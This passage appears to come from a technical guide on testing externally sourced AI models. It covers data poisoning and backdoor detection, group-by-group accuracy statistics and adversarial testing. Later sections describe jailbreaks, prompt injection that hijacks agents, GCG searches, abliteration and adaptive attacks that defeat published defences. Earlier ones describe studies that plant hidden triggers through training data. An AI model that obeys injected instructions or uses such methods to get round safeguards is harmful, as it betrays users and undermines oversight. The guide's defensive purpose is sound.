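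Suppose 250 documents out of 10 million contain poison. The chance that a randomly chosen document is one of them is *p* = 250 / 10,000,000 = 0.000025. As in the rule of three, the chance that a sample of *n* documents contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a sample of 10,000:

(1 − 0.000025)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

Someone who reads 10,000 documents therefore has a 78% chance of seeing no poison at all. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, they would have to read about 3/*p* documents, or 120,000, which would take 1,000 hours at 30 seconds each. That is 1.2% of the dataset, and the share stays the same for a larger dataset with the same 250 poisoned documents. In a dataset of a billion documents, reviewers would have to read 12 million.

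These figures assume that reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two doctoral students in medicine searched 200 medical texts for poisoned ones. They were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned texts found with the share of flagged texts that were poisoned, and is 1 for a perfect search. Their average was 0.49 when 20 texts were poisoned and 0.09 when two were. A reviewer who recognises half of the poisoned documents needs to read 240,000 documents for the same 95% chance.

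Manually reviewing a few hundred records will reveal common faults, such as a 10% rate of wrong labels. When looking for rare poisoned records, reviewers use their time better by examining records that another check has flagged.

### Faulty test sets

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines the standard test for software that sorts scanned documents. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 pages in 16 classes, taken from records released through lawsuits against tobacco companies. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with error rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole collection, a model that always gave the correct class would score only about 89.5%. The best published accuracy is 98.8%, so the leading models must have learned to repeat many of the labelling mistakes.

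About 35.2% of the test pages also had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. This overlap is called leakage, and it meant a model could classify those pages correctly by memorising the training pages. Another problem was the identification codes that lawyers had stamped on 92% of the pages. A classifier that used only features of these codes reached 69% accuracy, and a leading model lost 11 points when Larson and Leach removed the codes. An organisation whose documents have no such stamps could expect worse results than the published score.

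Correcting a test set can raise or lower the scores, and it is hard to guess in advance which way they will move or by how much. When Larson and Leach fixed all the defects and retrained 13 models, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points.

Correcting the wrong labels in a test set can change which model ranks first, according to a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues that Larson and Leach cite. Some newer test sets have more wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that human checkers found about 36% of the labels wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, and that AI judges put the figure between 37% and 58%. A test set built from images that models get wrong tends to include mislabelled ones, because a model that gives the right answer to a mislabelled image is marked wrong. Anyone who builds a test from a model's failures should relabel the images first.

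Leakage is harder to check for when the model comes from outside, since few suppliers disclose their training data. The safest test cases are the organisation's own unpublished records, or records created after the supplier finished training the model.

A test set can also contain the same poison as the training data. Suppose the bank gets its test emails from the supplier of the poisoned training set, and some of them contain the product code and are labelled "no action needed". The backdoored model gives those emails the same label and is scored as correct, while a clean model is marked wrong for sending them to the right department. To avoid this, the bank should take test emails from its own inbox and have its own staff label them.

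### What filters catch

A filter scores each record and removes the suspicious ones. Some filters count unusual words, some look for records whose embeddings lie far from the rest, and others use a language model to judge each record. Filters work well against crude poisoning. Draganov and colleagues found that a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each caught every example containing an inserted nonsense word.

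The same filters failed against the team's own attack. In one example, the researchers instructed a model to love the United Kingdom, had it write short answers to everyday questions, and deleted every answer that referred to the country. Models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it. No filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the AI judge had a full description of the attack. The filters flagged clean examples at similar rates, so they were hardly better than chance. Rewriting every answer with another model helped only sometimes. In one model, it reduced the rate of naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the United Kingdom went up.

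Filters did little better in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026). Most versions of three anomaly detectors and an AI judge found no poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378.

Filtering takes fairly little compute, but its false alarms can discard a lot of good data. Draganov and colleagues' word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of clean examples. At that rate, filtering 10 million documents would remove about 360,000 good ones in the hope of catching 250 bad ones. The losses would also be uneven, because an anomaly detector flags whatever is unusual, including rare diseases and minority dialects. Before deleting anything, testers should compare removal rates for each class and source, and have someone who knows the subject read a sample of the flagged records. Otherwise the filter may leave some groups under-represented.

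### Comparing models trained on different parts

Comparing models trained on different parts of a dataset may reveal a faulty part, because the model trained on that part may give different answers from the others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends such comparisons in its supply chain guidance, but warns that the resources they need may make them impractical for lower-risk uses.

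The test can miss a backdoor if the tester divides the data at random. Ten random parts of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents would contain about 25 each. Judging by Souly and colleagues' results, that is too few for any of the ten models to learn the backdoor, so their outputs would all agree. Dividing the data by source, such as website or contractor, keeps one attacker's records together.

Part of a dataset can look harmless by itself but change a model's behavior when combined with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list included the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists requested without the name, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned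 Michael, and never otherwise. According to the researchers, the number task and the name always occur together in the original lists, so training links the German to the task. The added lists show the same task without German, which leaves only the name to link it to.

A better design is to leave out one source at a time. With ten sources, this means ten training runs plus one on the full dataset. Each of the ten models then predicts the labels of the source it did not train on, and the tester reads the records where the prediction differs from the label. This can catch careless labelling and the bank's poisoned emails, because the comparison uses the suspect records, including their triggers. It misses attacks such as Checkerboard, in which the altered images keep their correct labels.

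Checking a dataset with small models saves money but can miss a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor worked on only 13.1% of requests in their smallest model, which had 0.6 billion weights.

A source can also stand out for good reasons. If only one of ten hospitals treats children, the predictions of a model trained on the other nine will often differ from that hospital's labels, and discarding its records would remove nearly all the children from the dataset. Before deciding whether to drop a source, the tester should ask someone who knows the field to relabel a sample of its records.

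## Why one accuracy figure is not enough, and how to test group by group

A model can have high overall accuracy and still fail on a small group of cases. Once a test set has passed its checks, the tester should test the model separately on each subgroup that matters for the intended use.

### How an average hides a weak group

Aggregate accuracy is an average of the accuracies in each group, weighted by group size. Suppose 95% of a bank's test emails are in English and 5% in Portuguese, and a model sorts 96.8% of the English ones correctly but only 60% of the Portuguese ones:

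(0.95 × 96.8%) + (0.05 × 60%) = 91.96% + 3.00% = 94.96%

The supplier would report about 95%, the same figure as for a model that is right 95% of the time in both languages.

Errors on one group of cases can lower overall accuracy by no more than that group's share of the cases. If the product code that triggers a backdoor appears in one email per 100,000, a model that gets all of those emails wrong loses at most 0.001 percentage points of accuracy.

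The problem has a long history in medicine, where Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called it hidden stratification. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their work and gives the example of a model with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare but aggressive cancer. Public leaderboards for language models rarely report results by group.

Averages mislead even more when a model estimates a total, because errors in different groups can cancel out. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) warns of this in language models that stand in for survey respondents. For example, 20% of younger people and 60% of older people might buy a product, with the two groups equally large. A model that predicts 40% for each group would get the total right despite being off by 20 percentage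 points in both groups.

### When the user's cases differ from the supplier's

The weights in the average come from the supplier's test set, and the user's cases may have a different mix. Suppose the bank wants the model for a branch where 30% of emails are in Portuguese, and a second model is also available:

| | English | Portuguese | Supplier's mix (5% Portuguese) | Branch's mix (30% Portuguese) |
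|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96.8% | 60% | 95.0% | 85.8% |
| Model B | 94.0% | 85% | 93.6% | 91.3% |

Model A is the more accurate of the two on the supplier's test set but the less accurate at the branch, though neither model has changed. A user who has the supplier's results by group can do this calculation before running any tests. The calculation assumes that the branch's Portuguese emails are about as difficult as the supplier's, which only a test on the branch's own emails can confirm.

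Models can also score equally on one test set and differ on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with equally strong test results. Several rules may fit the training data equally well. A model that detects eye disease could rely on the blood vessels or on the colours typical of one camera, and a test set from the same camera would not show which. The rule a model learns can depend on the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In one experiment, ten models for retinal photographs differed only in their seeds, but their results diverged on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

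*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models with different seeds gave to each possible next word. The models' predictions diverged during training, and only the larger models' predictions later converged again. The models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones.

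Different types of model trained on the same data can also disagree about particular groups. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) trained five types of model to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. In 67 of 158 patient groups, at least two of the models differed by more than a preset limit. Underspecification explains only part of this, because some of the five models also performed worse overall.

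Someone choosing between two finished models can test both without considering how other seeds would have changed them. The seed matters when the supplier's results come from a different training run, or when the supplier retrains the model. A retrained model may have the same overall accuracy but do poorly on a different group, so the group tests need repeating. Variation between seeds is also a reason to doubt small improvements. If accuracy varies by 1% between seeds, a difference of about 1% between two methods is highly likely to lead to a false claim that one is better, however large the test set, according to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025).

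### Choosing the groups and the limit

The tester should choose the groups from the intended use before seeing any results. Kutzner and colleagues give the example of an electricity tariff that rewards people for charging their cars at certain hours. Whether a household has its own charging point is probably more informative than its members' age or income, because it determines whether they can change when they charge. Starting from practical differences like this also limits the number of groups.

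Technical properties also belong on the list, including device, file format, language, text length and image angle. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a model that looks for an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. The model found 48% of the enlarged hearts in men and 46% in women. The direction of the X-ray beam made a much larger difference. The model found 59% when the beam passed from back to front and 46% when it passed from front to back, which magnifies the heart's outline and makes its size harder to judge.

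Before testing, the tester also needs to write down the lowest acceptable result and the largest acceptable gap. The bank might require at least 90% accuracy in every language and no gap above five percentage points. These limits should depend on how much harm a mistake would cause. A tester who sets them after seeing the results may be tempted to choose limits the model already meets.

### Choosing a measure that works across groups

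Accuracy can differ between two groups even if the model recognises a disease equally well in both. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model correctly clears. Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. These determine accuracy:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

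A model with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% is 90.5% accurate in a group where 10% have the disease and 77% accurate in a group where 40% have it. The 13.5-point gap comes entirely from the difference in prevalence.

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a free statistical toolbox for group testing, lists other measures that do not allow fair comparisons. Precision (the share of positive calls that are correct) and the F1 score both change with prevalence. The usual measure of calibration (how well predicted risks match actual frequencies) changes with the number of cases. A common alternative, AUROC, does not depend on prevalence. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

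AUROC can hide differences in error rates between groups, however, because it ignores the threshold, the score above which the model calls a case positive. In one of Sutariya and Petersen's examples, a model that identified chest X-rays with no finding had significantly different specificity between racial groups, but its AUROC did not differ significantly. The model ranked patients about equally well in every group, but the same threshold produced different error rates. In their other example, on skin lesions, accuracy differed between groups mainly because of prevalence, and AUROC again did not differ significantly. A tester who will use the model with a fixed threshold should report sensitivity and specificity at that threshold, alongside AUROC.

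### How many cases a group needs

If the bank tests 50 Portuguese emails and the model sorts 30 correctly, its measured accuracy is 60%. The true figure could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. For a measured share *p*, a sample of *n* cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its centre and margin are:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

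With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 50, the centre is 0.593 and the margin 0.131, so the interval runs from about 46% to 72%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods and found that the Wilson interval and the similar Jeffreys interval performed best on right-or-wrong results.

The whole interval lies below the bank's minimum of 90%, so 50 emails are enough to show that the model fails in Portuguese. A sample of that size would rarely be enough to show that it passes, because even with 47 correct out of 50, or 94%, the interval would run from 84% to 98%, and the bank would need more emails before deciding.

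Planning the sample in advance avoids such an undecided result. To measure a share *p* to within a margin *d*, the tester needs roughly this many cases:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

At an accuracy of about 90%, a margin of five points takes about 140 cases and a margin of two points about 860. Finding a gap between two groups of equal size takes approximately this many cases in each, for an 80% chance of detecting it:

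*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For accuracies of 95% and 85%, that is about 140 cases per group. For 95% and 90%, it is about 430.

These numbers refer only to the cases used to calculate the measure. Sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the disease, so a group of 500 patients with 10% prevalence provides just 50 cases. A random sample contains few members of small groups. If 5% of emails are in Portuguese, collecting 140 of them takes about 2,800 random emails. It is quicker to pick extra Portuguese emails on purpose, then weight each group by its real share when calculating the overall figure.

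Even large datasets can be too small for detailed group tests. Adu Bonsu had 50,650 test patients, but only 57 (36.5%) of the 156 groups for which the number of cases needed could be calculated had enough; it could not be calculated for another two groups. The share with enough cases was 75% for groups defined by one attribute, such as age, 31.3% for those defined by two, and zero for those defined by three.

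### Testing many groups at once

A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a gap where none exists. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 gaps must be significant at the 0.25% level. The Holm–Bonferroni method gives the same protection and misses fewer real gaps. It orders the results from strongest to weakest, compares the strongest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first result that fails.

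Either correction makes real gaps harder to detect. With the Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons, the 7.85 in the sample-size formula becomes about 14.9, so each group needs nearly twice as many cases. A result of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't prove that the groups are equal. The interval is more informative because it gives the largest gap consistent with the data.

Making fewer comparisons also helps. Comparing every pair among 20 groups takes 190 tests, while comparing each group with all cases outside it takes 20. For groups defined by several attributes, Sutariya and Petersen use a stricter version that compares each group only with cases that differ on every attribute. For example, their software compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, and leaves out younger men and older women. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the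 results.

The ranking of the worst groups can change completely from one sample to the next. Adu Bonsu ranked patient groups with an index that combines the disagreement between two models with the group's death rate. The ranking barely correlated (0.03) with the disagreements in a separate part of the data. The top-ranked group, patients aged 80 or over with heart conditions, had only 581 patients, too few for a firm conclusion. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no real disagreement, the method still reported a disagreement 60.6% of the time.

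The index also ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals, and Adu Bonsu cites this as a reason to repeat the test at each site. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, since a hospital needed only 50 test patients to be included.

### Testing combinations of attributes

A model can pass tests on each attribute separately and still fail on a combination of them. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) drew wide attention to this by testing commercial programs that classify faces as male or female and finding the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. In 2019, Raji and Buolamwini studied how independent audits can make companies more accountable, and later researchers built test sets covering more attributes.

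Reporting results by group has since become a recommended standard, but many suppliers do not follow it. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which fewer than 19% of the devices had results by age group and fewer than 4% had information on race or ethnicity.

In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) extended such audits to combinations of personal attributes and image conditions. They trained two standard image models to classify gender on three public face datasets, then measured accuracy for combinations of race, age, lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses. The largest gap was on the UTKFace dataset, where one model was right on 92.34% of all images and 86.59% of those in its worst single image condition, bright lighting, but only 65.91% of those in its worst combination of attributes.

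The paper gives no group sizes or intervals, and the team used only one random seed. The smallest group that could produce 65.91% is 44 images, with 29 classified correctly. The Wilson interval would then run from 51% to 78%. Picking the worst of many small groups also exaggerates a gap. If 100 groups of 44 images all had a true accuracy of 92.34%, chance alone would typically bring the lowest down to about 82%. Since 66% is well below that, there probably is a weak group, though its true accuracy remains uncertain.

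After the audit, the researchers retrained the models in several ways and tested the same combinations again, but no method worked best throughout. Giving more weight to small groups during training raised the worst result on UTKFace from 65.91% to 74.19%. The new figure fits 23 correct images out of 31, which suggests that a different group may have become the worst one. With groups this small, the improvement could also be due to chance. Another method, which concentrates on the groups with the largest errors, reduced the gap from 26.43 to 16.68 points, partly because overall accuracy fell to 89.41%.

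The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Five age bands, two sexes, four scanners and six languages make 240 groups, so a test set of 5,000 cases would average about 21 per group. Testing only the two or three most important attributes together, as Kutzner and colleagues recommend, leaves more cases per group. Setting a minimum group size does too.

### Searching for groups that nobody named

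A model can perform poorly on groups that the records don't label. For example, a hospital may record a patient's age but not whether a pacemaker is visible in the X-ray. Subgroup discovery can find such groups. Software sorts the test cases into clusters with similar features, and the tester measures the model's accuracy on each cluster. This method needs only the tested model's outputs and a second model that describes the inputs, so it also works when the tested model is a hosted service.

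Bissoto and colleagues tried this with a public collection of 223,228 chest X-rays that has unusually detailed records. They trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on 80% of the images and kept 22,281 for the final test. The model's accuracy on the test images was 87%, its sensitivity 47% and its specificity 94%.

The researchers used CLIP, a general model trained on ordinary pictures and captions, to convert each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They shortened the embeddings and combined them with the X-ray model's prediction for each image. They then used a clustering program to look for 15 groups in a separate set of 22,263 images, and used the result to assign each test image to a group.

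They compared every group with all the remaining test images. For accuracy, sensitivity and specificity they used Wilson intervals and a standard test for the difference between two shares. For AUROC they estimated intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from each group, and used DeLong's test, a standard method for comparing AUROC values. They applied the Bonferroni correction throughout. The results tables give these ranges:

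| | Groups from recorded attributes | Groups from clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 17 | 15 |
| Images per group | 711–18,894 | 223–4,354 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 10–24% | 8–61% |
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.95 | 0.61–0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.89–1.00 | 0.02–0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.82–0.91 | 0.67–0.89 |
| Groups with a significant accuracy gap | 8 | 11 |

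The specificity range for recorded attributes leaves out two impossible values. For patients with edema (fluid in the lungs), the table gives an accuracy of 0.80, a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.10. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, so it cannot be higher than both. The row for lung lesions has the same error. Both rows would make sense if the table mistakenly gave the false alarm rate in place of specificity, in which case the specificities would be 0.90 and 0.97.

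### Whether the clusters are really weak groups

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that clustering exposed larger gaps than the recorded attributes did. They argue that prevalence cannot fully explain the gaps, because sensitivity and specificity, which do not depend on prevalence, also differed.

However, the clustering used the model's own predictions, which can produce extreme values even if the model is not weak on any particular kind of patient. Suppose a tester divided the images only by whether the model called them positive. Among the positive calls, sensitivity would be 100% and specificity 0%, because the model called every image in that group positive. Among the negative calls, it would be the reverse. This would happen with any model that makes some mistakes. AUROC also tends to fall within such groups, because patients are harder to rank when their scores are nearly the same.

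The cluster with the lowest accuracy, A5, fits this explanation. The researchers could describe it only as having positive predictions. Its sensitivity was 0.98, its specificity 0.02 and its accuracy 0.61. The model labelled almost every image in A5 positive, so its accuracy matched the share of images that showed an enlarged heart, which was the highest of any cluster. A5 was the only group of either kind with a significant difference in AUROC.

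Two other clusters with low accuracy, A9 and A10, also had many positive predictions. Without these three clusters, accuracy ranges from 0.83 to 0.92, a narrower range than for recorded attributes. The study therefore does not establish that clustering finds larger accuracy gaps between kinds of patient. A fairer comparison would repeat the clustering without the predictions, or check how large the gaps are when images are grouped by prediction alone.

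Some of the clusters still seem useful. Accuracy on side-view images was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.83, 0.85 and 0.91 in three clusters made up largely of such images. Grouping images only by their recorded view would not show this difference. In cluster A10, the researchers noticed many pacemakers. Retraining the model with extra attention to that cluster raised its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 70.0% to 73.2% on images labelled for pacemakers. Only 200 test images had such labels, so the gain is uncertain. The researchers also tested whether the method could find known differences by adding a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to some images. The clusters separated all four combinations of these marks, but the marks were designed to affect the model strongly, so real weaknesses may be harder to find.

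Descriptions of clusters can mislead. The researchers described cluster A0 as men with a high body mass index. The model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in that cluster, so they suggested that doctors check such patients themselves. But the model found 48% of enlarged hearts among all men and 47% among all morbidly obese patients, about the same as in the whole test set. Weight and sex alone therefore do not seem to explain the failures, and a rule based on them could send the wrong patients for review.

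*Beyond Metadata* (2026) also notes that discovered groups may have no clear clinical meaning, and describes a method that ties them to properties a person can check. *CB-SLICE* (2026) judges a cluster by whether most of its cases share the same known fault, which is possible only in test collections where somebody has already identified the faults.

A tester can treat each cluster as a lead. Someone who knows the subject should look at a sample of its cases, without the model's predictions, and try to name a property they share. The tester can then collect new cases with that property and test the model on them. If the gap appears again, the tester adds the property to the list of named groups. If nobody can name a shared property, the tester can still apply the same clustering to new data to see whether the gap persists.

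### What a gap means

Researchers disagree about whether unequal performance is evidence of unfairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose members differ in health, circumstances or other relevant respects. If the predicted outcome is more common in one group than another, a model that predicts risk as accurately as the data allow in every group will usually have unequal error rates. Forcing those rates to match could make its predictions worse for some groups.

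Their proposed adjustment compares each group with the whole test set after weighting the test set to have the same mix of cases. Suppose the bank's model sorts 95% of routine emails and 70% of complaints correctly, whatever the customer's age. Routine emails make up 80% of what younger customers send and 40% of what older customers send:

younger customers: (0.8 × 95%) + (0.2 × 70%) = 90%

older customers: (0.4 × 95%) + (0.6 × 70%) = 80%

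If the tester weights the whole test set to contain 40% routine emails and 60% complaints, the model's accuracy on it is also 80%. The mix of emails then explains the entire 10-point gap. If accuracy on older customers' emails had been 74%, six points of the gap would need another explanation.

The choice of what to balance depends on why the groups differ. Balancing the inputs works if the same input leads to the same outcome in every group. Balancing the true outcomes works if only prevalence differs and the model does not use group membership. The tester can also balance the model's risk scores, which checks whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. In an experiment with US census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment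 in public health insurance.

The adjustment can make a bad model look acceptable. A model that ignores group membership and guesses badly for everyone may show no gap between groups once the inputs are balanced. The method also cannot distinguish gaps caused by poor training from gaps that even the best model would have. Both the ordinary and adjusted comparisons can be wrong if the test data do not represent the people the organisation will use the model on.

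A model that performs equally well for every group can still be unfair. Suppose doctors have often overlooked a disease in women, so many women who had it are labelled "healthy" in the data. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes could be equally accurate for men and women according to these labels, while missing many more ill women than ill men. This is another reason to check for wrong labels before measuring anything. Fairness also depends on what people do with the predictions, which an accuracy test does not measure.

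A gap in accuracy can be a reason not to use a model even when its cause is known. If the bank needs 90% accuracy for all its customers, 80% for older customers is too low. Knowing the cause is useful mainly for choosing a remedy. The bank could have staff handle complaints from customers of every age, since those are the emails the model gets wrong. For medical images, Bissoto and colleagues suggest adjusting the model's risk estimates when the weak group differs in something relevant to the disease, such as age, and taking another image when the angle is the problem. If the model relies on something irrelevant, such as a pacemaker, they recommend retraining it.

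## Testing with inputs chosen to cause failure

A model that handles 95% of ordinary inputs correctly may still fail on nearly every adversarial input, meaning one chosen or altered to make the model fail. Such inputs exploit unintended weaknesses rather than a planted backdoor.

### How small changes defeat a classifier

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. To attack it, the tester takes an input that the model classifies correctly and looks for the small change that most increases the model's error:

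maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is the original input, such as the pixel values of an X-ray, and *y* is its correct label. The tester adds *δ*, a list of numbers, to *x*, and the model *f* produces the output *f*(*x* + *δ*). The loss *L* is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The size of the change, ‖*δ*‖, is often defined as the largest change to any single pixel value, and *ε* is the tester's limit on that size. With *ε* = 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, no pixel value may change by more than 2, which a person would rarely notice.

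Projected gradient descent changes the input to increase the model's loss and, unlike training, leaves the weights fixed. It needs white-box access. Software first calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to move each pixel value and how strongly the loss would respond. It then moves every value a little in the direction that increases the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and calculates the gradient again for the new image. After tens of steps, it usually starts again from another random point, because a single run can get stuck. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, simple algorithms of this kind break image defences far more effectively than any human could.

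Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large effect. Suppose an image consists of 150,000 numbers, and moving any one of them by one step shifts the model's score by 0.0001. If each number moves two steps up or down at random, most of the shifts cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.08. If each number moves two steps in whichever direction is harmful, the shifts add up to 150,000 × 2 × 0.0001 = 30. Real models do not respond this evenly, but the example explains why a model can tolerate random noise and still fail under attack.

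Attacks on text classifiers usually swap words for others with similar meanings, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and keep the swaps that most disrupt the classifier's predictions. The results depend heavily on which attack is used. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), one classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to 58% under an attack called A2T, and to 26% under TextFooler. A tester who ran only A2T would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

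### Attacks on language models and agents

Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is an attack in which the user words such a request so that the model complies anyway.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually an outsider who plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a document, a web page or an email. The danger is greatest for agents, which are models that can use tools. If the bank allowed its email model to forward messages, a stranger could email it an instruction to forward a customer's statement to another address. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls this agent hijacking. It happens because the developer's instructions and the outside data reach the model as one input, with no clear separation.

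Automated jailbreak searches resemble the attack on classifiers. One well-known method, GCG, alters a harmful request to maximise the probability that the model will begin its reply by agreeing. The gradient only indicates which words are worth trying, so the software has to test many candidates. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. They consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that rewrite the text directly, often with the help of another language model.

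Testing a model only with single messages can miss many of its failures. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Depending on the model, attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, two to ten times the rate for single-message attacks.

### What changes when the model comes from outside

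Attackers can study a model with public weights on their own computers for as long as they like, and no supplier can see their failed attempts or close their accounts. Such a model's refusals can be very fragile. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the Chinese open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under attack.

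A fine-tune may inherit weaknesses from its base model even if its weights are secret. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, used GCG to generate jailbreaks on several base models and tried them on five fine-tunes of each. Jailbreaks from a fine-tune's own base worked significantly better than those from unrelated models. The search did not require querying the fine-tune, so query limits on the finished service would not have prevented it. The researchers could also use the base model's internal activity to predict which jailbreaks would transfer, which suggests that the weakness existed before fine-tuning. A tester who knows which base model was used should therefore attack that model too, then try the successful attacks on the fine-tune.

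Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, because refusals are learned behaviour and further training on examples that contain only helpful answers can erode them. Some people remove refusals deliberately, for instance by a method called abliteration. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that open-weight models are vulnerable to this, so tests that use prompts alone give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them.

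The effect on other kinds of robustness is harder to predict. In the 2025 experiments on text classifiers, the A2T attack succeeded in 25% of cases against a classifier trained on one dataset. The success rate was 19% when the researchers first trained the classifier on a second dataset, and 33% when they used a third dataset instead of the second. Results for a base model are therefore a poor guide to the robustness of a particular fine-tune.

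### Why fixed test suites overstate robustness

A standard attack suite is a fixed collection of published attacks. Developers can train a defence on those attacks, or similar ones, until it blocks them all, but an attacker who changes the wording may still get through.

CAISI demonstrated this in January 2025 with AgentDojo, a public test in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used during development. The new attacks also worked in the three environments the team had not designed them for.

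The strongest recent study of such adaptive attacks is by Nasr and colleagues, with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Their software repeatedly proposed attacks, tried them on the defended model and revised the most promising. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% with the fixed AgentDojo attacks to 96% with the adaptive ones. The rate rose from as little as 1% to above 95% against two other defences, one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text and one that marks which text to trust.

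The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore still fail against people.

The study shows that the original near-zero rates depended on weak attacks. Its own rates are not forecasts of how often real attacks will succeed, because the researchers assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and, when they attacked detectors, gave the search access to the detector's confidence score. The results also do not rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks for different defences.

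Even an attacker with much less information can do better than a fixed suite. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their attack program only a few tries and told it only whether each one had succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on this agent, only Progent withstood the adapted ones. Progent restricts which tools the agent may use for the user's request, so it does not have to recognise an attack. Attacks also succeeded much more often when users let the content the agent read determine its actions, so a test that uses only precise user instructions can underestimate the risk.

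Some comparisons exaggerate the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. But the fixed rate came from 420 cases and the adaptive rate from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, which could explain part of the increase. With only 40 cases, the 95% interval around 50% is also wide, from 35% to 65%.

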